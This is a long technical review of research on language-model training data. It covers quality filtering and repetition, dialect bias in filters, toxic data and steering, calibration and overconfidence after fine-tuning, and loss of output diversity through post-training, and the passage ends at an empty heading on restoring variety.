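The filter helps only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong documents than of the correct ones. If 90% of the documents give the right answer and the filter keeps wrong documents half as often as correct ones, the right answer's share rises to about 95%. If the filter keeps both kinds equally often, nothing changes, and if it removes nearly all the correct documents, the result gets worse. The researchers had GPT-5 mini check web documents related to exam questions in four subjects, and documents supporting the right answer outnumbered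 those contradicting it by more than ten to one. But the subjects were academic, such as astronomy and medical genetics, and the popular myths in TruthfulQA would be a harder test.

### How far off is the point where filters stop helping?

Mohri and colleagues tested how scale affects the result by comparing unfiltered text with RefinedWeb alone, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. With larger samples, models needed more passes through the data before unfiltered text gave better results than RefinedWeb. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. For a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest sample.

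They extend these trends to the whole pool of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that unfiltered text could become the better choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs, though they cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. Two ways of fitting the trend gave similar answers, but both use the same measured crossing points and extrapolate to a pool 24,000 times larger than any tested. The estimate also doesn't cover when unfiltered text would overtake DCLM-Baseline, the more strictly filtered set.

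### A small filtered set that kept winning

*Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, April 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers started with nearly 500 million German web documents. A large language model rated 500,000 of them for coherence, information and educational value, and smaller models trained to reproduce those ratings scored the rest. The documents that met the threshold on all three criteria, about 5% of the total, formed a set of 28 billion tokens called Dense-Core. The researchers compared training on Dense-Core several times with training on a random selection of documents once.

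| Model size | Training tokens | Random text, read once | Dense-Core, repeated | Passes through Dense-Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 100 billion | 34.4% | 39.2% | 3.6 |
| 350 million | 200 billion | 34.8% | 40.2% | 7.2 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 36.8% | 42.0% | 3.6 |

The scores are averages over six tests. Dense-Core scored higher in every comparison, and its lead did not shrink with the larger model or the longer training. The biggest gains were on school science, which an educational filter might be expected to favor, but the models also got better at predicting the last word of a story passage. After the 350-million-parameter models were fine-tuned on the same example answers, AI judges marked 14.4% of the Dense-Core model's answers correct, compared with 9.1% for the random-text model.

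A model that started with random text and switched to Dense-Core halfway through training scored 37.6%, worse than one trained on Dense-Core throughout. Training on broad data first and expert data last, which worked for robots, did not help here. A model trained on another research group's filtered German set, repeated 4.8 times, scored 33.1%, below the one trained on random text. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models used to rate the set's documents.

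### Compute, model size and the supply of text

The two studies differ greatly in how much they repeated their training text. A training run of 10 billion tokens would go through Mohri and colleagues' unfiltered sample 15 times, the RefinedWeb version 115 times and DCLM-Baseline about 710 times. After that many repetitions, a model has little left to learn from the filtered text, and even poor documents offer something new. The German models went through their filtered set at most seven times. Their training also ended long before the random text ran out, so every poor document they were trained on took the place of repeating a good one.

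*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers a useful way to describe this, based on whether computation, text or model size limits a training run. Computation was the limit in the German study, so it was better to use it on the best text. In Mohri and colleagues' longest runs, text was the limit, so throwing any away was a mistake. Their smallest models were too small to absorb the noise, so filtering helped no matter how long they trained.

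*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number of times to repeat training text depended mainly on its subject matter, somewhat on model size, and hardly at all on how much unique text there was.

The studies differ in more than scale. The random German text had already been deduplicated and lightly filtered, so it was much cleaner than raw Common Crawl. Aynetdinov and colleagues scored their models on tests, while Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well theirs predicted text, and filters can improve test scores without improving prediction. A decisive experiment would use the same text and the same measures, and keep adding computation until the filtered set was used up.

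Fan, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, came close to this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training on sets chosen for quality alone worked well at first, but the gains shrank as training went on. In a pool with more near-duplicates, the top 20% by quality ended up producing a worse model than the raw text. This fits the supply explanation, although the filtered documents were also more alike, so they would run out of new information sooner.

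Filtering is still the better choice for a developer who has far more text than computation. The argument for dropping the filter applies to large models trained for a long time on a limited supply of text.

### Useful text that filters miss

A reference set made of explanations and conversations contains little programming code. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the DCLM classifier with a method that ignores quality and picks documents unlike those it has already chosen. Each method kept 40% of the same web text, and the researchers trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on each selection. They measured how well the models predicted code in bits per byte, where lower is better.

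| Web text | Code, web text only | Code, after adding 30% code data | Language tests, web text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.73 | 0.645 | 47.7% |
| Chosen by quality | 2.67 | 0.637 | 50.2% |
| Chosen for diversity | 2.56 | 0.625 | 48.9% |

The diverse selection did better on code than the quality filter, and a small gap remained even after the researchers added a large amount of real code. They describe this as a collapse caused by quality filtering. That is too strong, since the quality filter still beat random selection on code, though by less than the diverse selection did, and had the best scores on the language tests.

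Selecting text for both properties at once may avoid some of this loss. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with two large collections in *Spokes* and beat random sampling by 1.5 and 1.4 percentage points on average. They beat quality filtering alone by 1.0 and 1.9 points, so on the second collection the quality filter did about 0.5 points worse than random sampling.

Removing a subject completely from the training data does more harm as scale increases. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) deliberately removed a subject and found that the models' predictions on that subject improved more slowly as computation increased. An accidental omission could therefore matter more for large models than small experiments suggest.

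### Whose writing gets removed

The classifier used to filter GPT-3's training data treated sources such as Wikipedia and books as good text. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues ran a copy of it on high-school newspapers and found that it was more likely to rate articles from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas as high quality, according to *AboutMe* (2024). *AboutMe* tested filters on people's descriptions of themselves on their websites and found that the filters favor some occupations, social roles and regions over others, partly because they favor certain topics.

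*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 training collections for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. An automatic classifier found it in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has little filtering, and about 0.03% in FineWeb. In FineWeb-Edu, which consists of FineWeb documents selected for educational value, the share was 0.0009%, so this selection cut it to roughly a thirtieth.

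Simple word lists can have a similar effect. A list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents from the C4 collection but 37% of the documents the classifier had labeled as African American Language.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove text labeled African American Language than text labeled as what they call White Mainstream English. But the classifier that assigned these labels was often wrong. Native speakers who checked documents from C4 found features of African American Language in fewer than half of those given that label, and in only 23% of those with the highest classifier scores. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The filter comparison used only documents with high scores, so some of the difference may come from filters correctly removing such lists.

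Even without quality filters, web text would not be a fair sample of how people write, and a base model meant to represent ordinary people would inherit its distortions. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 documents with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements imitating the dialect, and rap lyrics were common.

Filters against repetition carry a similar risk. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) finds that repeated text wastes computation, but warns against removing text on minority subjects or in less common languages just because it looks repetitive.

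### Toxic text in pretraining

Quality filters also miss most toxic content, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), so developers usually add a separate toxicity filter. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues asked whether this added filter makes the finished model less toxic.

They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One, steering, finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

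| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
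| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Before any treatment, the model pretrained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model pretrained on clean text, but it was less toxic after every treatment. The two models in each row had the same treatment and differed only in pretraining, while comparisons between rows mix changes in data and objective.

Li and colleagues suggest that when a model sees few toxic examples, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those ideas, and that more examples make the representation more distinct. In support, they found that simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified toxic text slightly more accurately in a model trained with 4chan data. With steering, the benefit of adding 4chan data peaked when it made up about 10% of the training data and then shrank.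 The researchers expect the best share to vary with the model and the data.

Strong steering also damaged general language ability, especially in the model trained with 4chan data. A fairer comparison uses medium steering for the 4chan model and strong steering for the clean one, so that the damage is similar. The 4chan model was then less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, which did little damage to either model, the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests.

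The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models. Strong steering lowered the success rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the one with 4chan data. That difference is 15 prompts out of 200 and could be due to chance.

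## Does copying experts make a model overconfident?

A quality filter can select good documents, but it can't ensure that the model has the knowledge their writers relied on. A pharmacist who writes that two drugs are safe together may have checked a reference book first. If the training data includes the pharmacist's answers but not the checks behind them, a model can learn to make similar claims with the same certainty about drugs the data never covered.

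*Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Leo Gao, explains how this happens. Write x for what the expert and the model both see, and h for what only the expert knows. Behavior cloning then learns

P(a|x) = Σ P(a|x, h) P(h|x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of h. Sampling an action from this policy is the same as guessing h and then acting as if the guess were a fact. The expert had no reason to ask a question or express doubt, so the model doesn't learn to do so either.

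Differences in skill have the same effect. An expert who is good at mental arithmetic rarely needs a calculator, and a model that copies the expert but is worse at arithmetic will use one too rarely. If the model is better than the expert, it will waste effort using a calculator for sums it could have done itself. The problem is therefore a mismatch between demonstrator and model, and training on expert data makes overconfidence the more likely result.

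### Measuring overconfidence

Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time and sounds 95% sure. A model that imitates the expert knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. It guesses the other 40 and gets two right. It sounds 95% sure of every answer but is right only 62% of the time, a gap of 33 percentage points.

Expected calibration error averages such gaps over the confidence bins. For N answers, it is

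ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and accuracy_m and confidence_m are the averages in that bin. All 100 answers in the example fall into one bin, so the error is 33 points.

A low score does not make a model's confidence useful. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out, a model can reach zero by always stating its average accuracy. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), exposes this. Here are three ways the model in the example could state its confidence:

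| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 33 points | 0.34 |
| Always 62% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 100% on known answers, 5% on guesses | 0 | 0.02 |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish confidence as the probabilities a model gives to its answers, as what it states in words, and as behavior such as hedging or declining to answer. These can differ. If the model in the example answers the same unfamiliar question many times, it may give twenty different answers about equally often. Its probabilities are then spread out, so it is unsure in the first sense, even though every answer sounds 95% certain.

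### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To measure what PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, already knew, they asked it each of a large set of factual questions with ten different prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.5. They then fine-tuned it on sets of equal size that differed in how well the model already knew the answers. The table shows its accuracy on new questions, in percent.

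| Model's answers before fine-tuning | All questions, training stopped early | All questions, after 50 passes | Questions it had reliably known, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right at temperature zero | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Right only at the higher temperature | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

Long training on facts the model didn't know made it get many questions wrong that it had reliably answered correctly before. The model learned these facts slowly, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. A linear fit across mixed training sets estimated that learning a full set of known facts raised accuracy by 7.3 points, while learning a full set of unknown facts lowered it by 8.3. The best training set consisted of facts the model sometimes got right, so limiting the data to facts it knows perfectly is too strict.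 These figures measure accuracy, not how confident the model was in its wrong answers.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three versions of a trivia dataset to test how it responds to unfamiliar questions. When all the training answers were correct, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that response instead. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions, how often the model said "I don't know" no longer depended on how familiar the test question was.

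Broad data includes novices, who often admit that they don't know something, but their doubt reduces a model's overconfidence only if it falls on questions that the model can't answer either. Novices and models probably miss some of the same questions, since obscure facts are also rare in training text. But Kang and colleagues tested the model to decide where to place the useful labels, so their result doesn't show that people's own doubts would reduce overconfidence.

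### Bluffing and forgetting

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts it knew, which is a different problem from learning to bluff about unfamiliar questions. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues studied this forgetting in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026). They fine-tuned a small Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known. Accuracy on those rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

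Their remedy is self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then continued training on all the facts with a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from the copy's. Accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. On Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, the method reduced the fall from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the answers worse.

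To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model about invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" in Greece, and others had random identifiers. With a million new places, realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while identifiers lowered it by at most 4. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with similar stored ones. They consider the result hard to explain if fine-tuning simply teaches a model to answer whether or not it has learned the facts, since both sets required the model to give answers it hadn't learned.

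That is good evidence about forgetting, but Gao's mechanism could still apply to unfamiliar questions. The test measured only facts the model had known, and a habit of bluffing wouldn't by itself make a model forget that Milan is in Italy. Self-distillation may therefore protect old knowledge without teaching the model to admit ignorance.

### Why pretraining tends to give calibrated answers

Base models also imitate writers who know more than the models do, yet their probabilities are often well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes this to the training objective. Suppose whenever a model gives its favored answer a probability of 70%, the answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% in these cases would reduce the average negative log-likelihood, by about 0.02 nats if there are only two possible answers. A model should learn such a simple correction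 during pretraining. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

To make the adjustment, the model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long calculation. According to the theory, then, the model should be well calibrated when it gives short answers, but may not be when it reasons first.

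The researchers checked this in more than 650 evaluations. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned through math problems before answering. On school math, the most common answer was nearly always right, but often only a modest share of samples agreed on it.

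This is consistent with Gao's argument, because the two claims concern different kinds of confidence. A model that guesses the expert's hidden information spreads its answers over the possibilities, so its probabilities can be right even when each answer sounds too sure.

The theory also doesn't require writers of varied skill, though it does require the test questions to resemble the training text. Broad text makes that more likely because it covers more kinds of question. Even then, calibration means matching what people write, which is not always true, so the paper excludes questions like those in TruthfulQA from its prediction.

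### Expert data, training objective or chat format?

Calibration usually gets worse after post-training, but studies disagree about which step is responsible. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was still fairly well calibrated, while the one with preference training was poorly calibrated. This suggests that the change in objective is responsible, since supervised fine-tuning still minimizes negative log-likelihood and preference training does not. But the preference stage also used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

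*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It tested the tuned models with and without the usual chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Measure | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
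|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| Calibration error of answer probabilities | 6.2 points | 19.3 points | 22.0 points |
| Calibration error of stated percentages | 39.3 points | 54.8 points | 60.8 points |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and the calibration error of the models' probabilities by 13.1 points. The chat format added only 2.7 points of error. Before adding the chat format, the increase in calibration error ranged from about 2 points for the largest Llama model to 32 for the smallest Gemma. Instruction tuning here means all of post-training, which changes the objective as well as the data, so the 13.1 points can't all be attributed to expert examples.

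Broad pretraining didn't produce calibrated statements. In the bottom row, even the base models' stated percentages were off by 39 points on average. The researchers asked about all four options separately, so three-quarters of the answers the models judged were wrong, and a model that always sounded sure did especially badly.

Two other studies suggest that supervised fine-tuning alone can worsen calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned several base models on example answers and found that calibration on MMLU got worse. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested Olmo 2 on trivia after successive stages of post-training and found it worse calibrated than the base model after each one.

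The studies may disagree partly because they measure confidence differently. Tan and colleagues average the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. Fine-tuning can raise this average just by teaching the model a standard way to phrase its answers. Grouping sampled answers by meaning, as in the Mistral comparison, removes this effect. But this effect can't explain the MMLU results, where phrasing matters much less. The studies also use different models and fine-tuning data.

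An experiment that kept the training objective the same gives better evidence on the role of data. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on science questions, varying the share it could already answer correctly. Training on those questions made the model overconfident, while training on the others improved its calibration. When the model trained on questions it could already answer, its accuracy leveled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising until it averaged over 85% even on wrong answers.

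This fits with a multiple-choice experiment by Kang and colleagues, though it seems to contradict the advice to train only on what the model knows. When the right answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over four options, the model spread its probabilities evenly on unfamiliar test questions. When those answers were always B or C, it split its probability between B and C. Unfamiliar examples can therefore teach a model to express uncertainty in its probabilities, even if they also teach it to write confident wrong answers and damage what it knew. A training set with only known answers gives the model few examples from which to learn to express uncertainty.

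The chat format thus accounts for about a sixth of the 15.8-point increase in the six-model study. None of these studies fine-tuned the same base model separately on expert answers and on a broad sample of human answers with the same objective, so they can't show how much of the rest comes from expert data and how much from the objective. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is also unclear how the newest commercial models compare.

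### Teaching a model to express doubt

Gao expected reinforcement learning to help, because a model that is consistently too sure or too unsure earns less reward. That depends on how the reward treats doubt. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also cost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it cost nothing, the model increasingly declined to answer them. With the second reward, answering pays only if the chance p of being right satisfies

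2p − 3(1 − p) > 0,

which means p must be above 60%. Many tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a developer who trains a model to score well on them is rewarding guesses.

Developers who use supervised fine-tuning can apply the same principle by testing the model first and adding expressions of doubt to the examples it gets wrong. They need to repeat the test for each new base model because models differ in what they don't know. Removing unknown facts from the training data protects accuracy but doesn't show the model how to respond when it lacks an answer. Removing known facts isn't a reliable fix either, since Wang and colleagues found that dropping 25% of the known examples improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another.

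### Label smoothing and corrections after training

Label smoothing changes the training target instead of the examples. Ordinary fine-tuning treats the demonstrated answer as having a probability of 100%. Label smoothing takes away a small share β and divides it equally among all K options:

target for the demonstrated answer = 1 − β + β/K.

With four options and a β of 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the demonstrated answer and 2.5% for each of the others, so pushing the model's confidence to 100% now raises its loss. Training on many people's answers similarly spreads the target across options, but only on questions where people disagree.

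Huang and colleagues found that label smoothing reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. It helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more than versions with 3 billion or 1 billion. They argue that small models with large vocabularies are less able to concentrate probability on one token, so they have less overconfidence to correct.

Smoothing every example also lowers confidence where high confidence is justified, and it slows the learning of new answers. Wang and colleagues applied smoothing and similar penalties only to examples the model already knew, identified during training by their low negative log-likelihood. For Llama 3 8B, this reduced calibration error by 57% on average compared with standard fine-tuning, while accuracy stayed about the same. The finding that known examples need the most smoothing is further evidence that easy, correct demonstrations can cause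 overconfidence.

Overconfidence can sometimes be reduced without retraining. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as the model's own instead of the user's. The difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on the measure of confidence. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about confidence lowered calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average. Models might learn this bias from training data in which nearly every assistant answer is correct.

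Tan and colleagues had the tuned model write the answer, then used the probabilities its base model gave to the same words as the confidence score. For Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered calibration error from 17 points to 3 on one trivia test, but only from 45 points to 25 on factual questions taken from real web searches. The base model's probabilities are more reliable than the tuned model's, but on harder questions they can still be far too high.

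## Does expert data narrow the range of what a model produces?

A model that puts too much probability on its favorite answer will also repeat that answer too often. Collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt agree, measures this. If a model gives answer y a probability of p(y), both answers are y with probability p(y)², so

C(p) = Σ p(y)².

In the three-move chess position, the expert model's collision probability is 0.90² + 0.09² + 0.01² ≈ 0.82. It is 0.55 for the model trained on the equal mix and 0.42 for the novice model.

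The expert model is the narrowest of the three, but it hasn't lost any of the variety in its training data, because two experts also agree 82% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) distinguishes faithful copying from further narrowing by dividing the model's collision probability by its source's. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people it copies, and a higher ratio means it is narrower. The expert model's ratio is 1 against experts but 1.95 against novices. Broad data don't guarantee a ratio of 1, since sampling the mixed model at a temperature of 0.5 raises its collision probability to 0.80, which is 1.44 times its source's.

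### Which stage of post-training removes variety?

Karouzos and colleagues followed three lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, all trained from the same base model. On 15 tasks, they measured how much the answers to each prompt differed in meaning, excluding any reasoning written before the answer. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each training stage.

| Line | Source of fine-tuning examples | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
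|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | Two AI models | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | Several sources, including three GPT models | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No fine-tuning | – | – | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning is still imitation, while the later stages change the training objective as well as the data. The narrowing of outputs during supervised fine-tuning is therefore the best evidence here about the effect of the data.

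Even the fine-tuning results are not a clean comparison of narrow and broad sources. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model, so its own fine-tuning raised diversity from 38% to 62%. Broader sources may explain the recovery, but the Instruct examples also left out the reasoning and added practice in calling software functions. The named demonstrators in both lines were AI systems, whose answers may be more alike than those of human experts. Preference training then removed most of the recovery.

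The RL-Zero models seem to have kept their variety partly because training changed them little. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they got between 50% and 61% right on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and report that this restored no diversity. That is true of most tasks, but in their results for summaries of Reddit posts, the final model's diversity score rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. An AI judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38%.

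Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, used a different measure of diversity, based on how well a base model can predict each answer when given the others. By this measure, the diversity of an earlier Olmo model's answers fell at every stage of post-training.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Post-training reduces variety partly by removing wrong answers, so on tasks with checkable answers Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among the correct answers alone. If post-training only removed errors, that measure would stay the same.

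The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column, calculated from their scores, is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
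| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval consisted of incorrect answers, but on the other five tasks, most of the drop also appeared among correct answers. For MBPP, the paper's text gives a figure of 38%, which is lower than its scores imply. A separate measure of program structure supports the higher figure, since the diversity of correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 to 0.69.

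These shares are rough. The base model solved few HumanEval problems, so its score for correct answers there comes from a small and probably easy set. Each comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't show whether the data or the objective removed the alternatives.

### Does fine-tuning always narrow a model?

Skobelev and colleagues argue that imitation has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. Let p be the source's distribution and q the trained model's. Let b(y) be the model's average error on answer y over many training runs, so that b(y) is positive if the model gives y too much probability. Then

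average C(q) − C(p) = V + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y) b(y),

where V is the variance of the model's probabilities between runs. The first two terms can't be negative, so they push toward narrowness, but the last can have either sign.

Suppose a model should copy the chess novices, whose collision probability is 0.42, but after every training run it gives each move a probability of one third. V is then zero, the squared errors add 0.087, and the last term subtracts 0.173. The model's collision probability is 0.33, so it is more varied than the novices. If it still plays like the experts after every run, the squared errors add 0.264 and the last term adds 0.134. Its collision probability is then 0.82, so it is too narrow. Whether the model is more or less varied than the novices depends on where it starts and how far training moves it.

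They also prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the mismatch that behavior cloning reduces. A model that fits its source closely enough must therefore have nearly the same collision probability.

To test this on human data, they fine-tuned four small chat models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started out too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth started near 1, but small training sets made it narrower, with a ratio as high as 2.2, before more data reversed the change. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. (A ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the answers are right. If 70% of people say yes and 70% of the model's answers are no, the collision probabilities are the same.)

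The researchers then fine-tuned the same models on accepted solutions from CodeNet, a collection of people's answers to programming problems, so the data were selected by attempt. They measured variety by comparing the programs' structure. Two models started out more varied than the human programmers and two less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level, a ratio of 1. A model trained only on successful attempts can therefore still learn more than one way to solve each problem, provided the data contain many.

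Ordinary fine-tuning often narrows the range of what a model produces. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) attributes this to two effects of small, curated datasets. The model learns the common patterns but neglects the rare ones, and it forgets some of the variety it learned in pretraining. The evidence for these causes is indirect. Training methods designed to counter each effect increase diversity, but a method that only made the model's predictions less confident might do the same.

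Preference training is different because it changes the target. In the standard theory, which Skobelev and colleagues summarize, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where p₀ is the model before preference training, r is the reward for an answer and β sets how strongly training holds the model to p₀. Suppose two answers start at 50% each, and raters like one slightly more, by 0.2 points of reward. With a β of 0.1, the favored answer ends up with 88%. More preference data of the same kind would only estimate this lopsided target more accurately.

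### When lost variety matters

Variety is most clearly useful when a model can try a problem many times. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Most of that difference arose because Think had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and the Think model answering without its reasoning, which both got about 49% of algebra problems right on the first try. Taking the most common answer raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the Think model's by 7. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse.

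Even with voting, the base model scored only 80% on GSM8K, well below the 93% that Think got with a single answer. Repeated attempts help more when a developer can check the answers, because only one has to be right. By that measure, the base model solved 95% of the GSM8K problems within 16 tries, about as many as the post-trained models did. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct on the first try (88% against 81%) but slightly fewer within 16 tries (96% against 98%).

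In creative work, the loss of variety hurts the collection as a whole rather than any one reader. Karouzos and colleagues found that stories from the final Think and Instruct models were about 63% less diverse than the base model's, yet an AI judge preferred them to the base model's stories 97% of the time. Similarly, in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), stories that people took turns writing and revising got lower ratings than AI stories but were much less alike.

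This narrowing doesn't look like imitation of expert writers. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue stories from *The New Yorker* and from two collections of nonprofessional fiction. On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's style varied about six times as much as the human writers' did. After supervised fine-tuning, the variation was close to the human level, at 0.84 times, but the style itself had moved further from that of the human writers. After preference training, the variation fell to about half the human level. The final model's style was closer to the nonprofessional stories than to *The New Yorker*, whichever collection it was continuing.

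The base model received only the opening of each story, while the others also received an instruction in a chat format, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the first drop. The study measured style, emotion and changes of topic, but not whether readers thought the stories were worse.

On contested questions, a model that always gives the same answer may hide real disagreement. Karouzos and colleagues used PRISM, a set of conversations, to test whether post-training imposes one perspective. On PRISM, the final Think and Instruct models each kept only 22% of the base model's diversity. The Think model's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's did not. The researchers can't tell whether those contradictions reflect different viewpoints or inconsistency. Low diversity is also ambiguous, because a model that fairly sets out the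 same three positions in every answer would score low without having dropped any of them.

### Restoring variety

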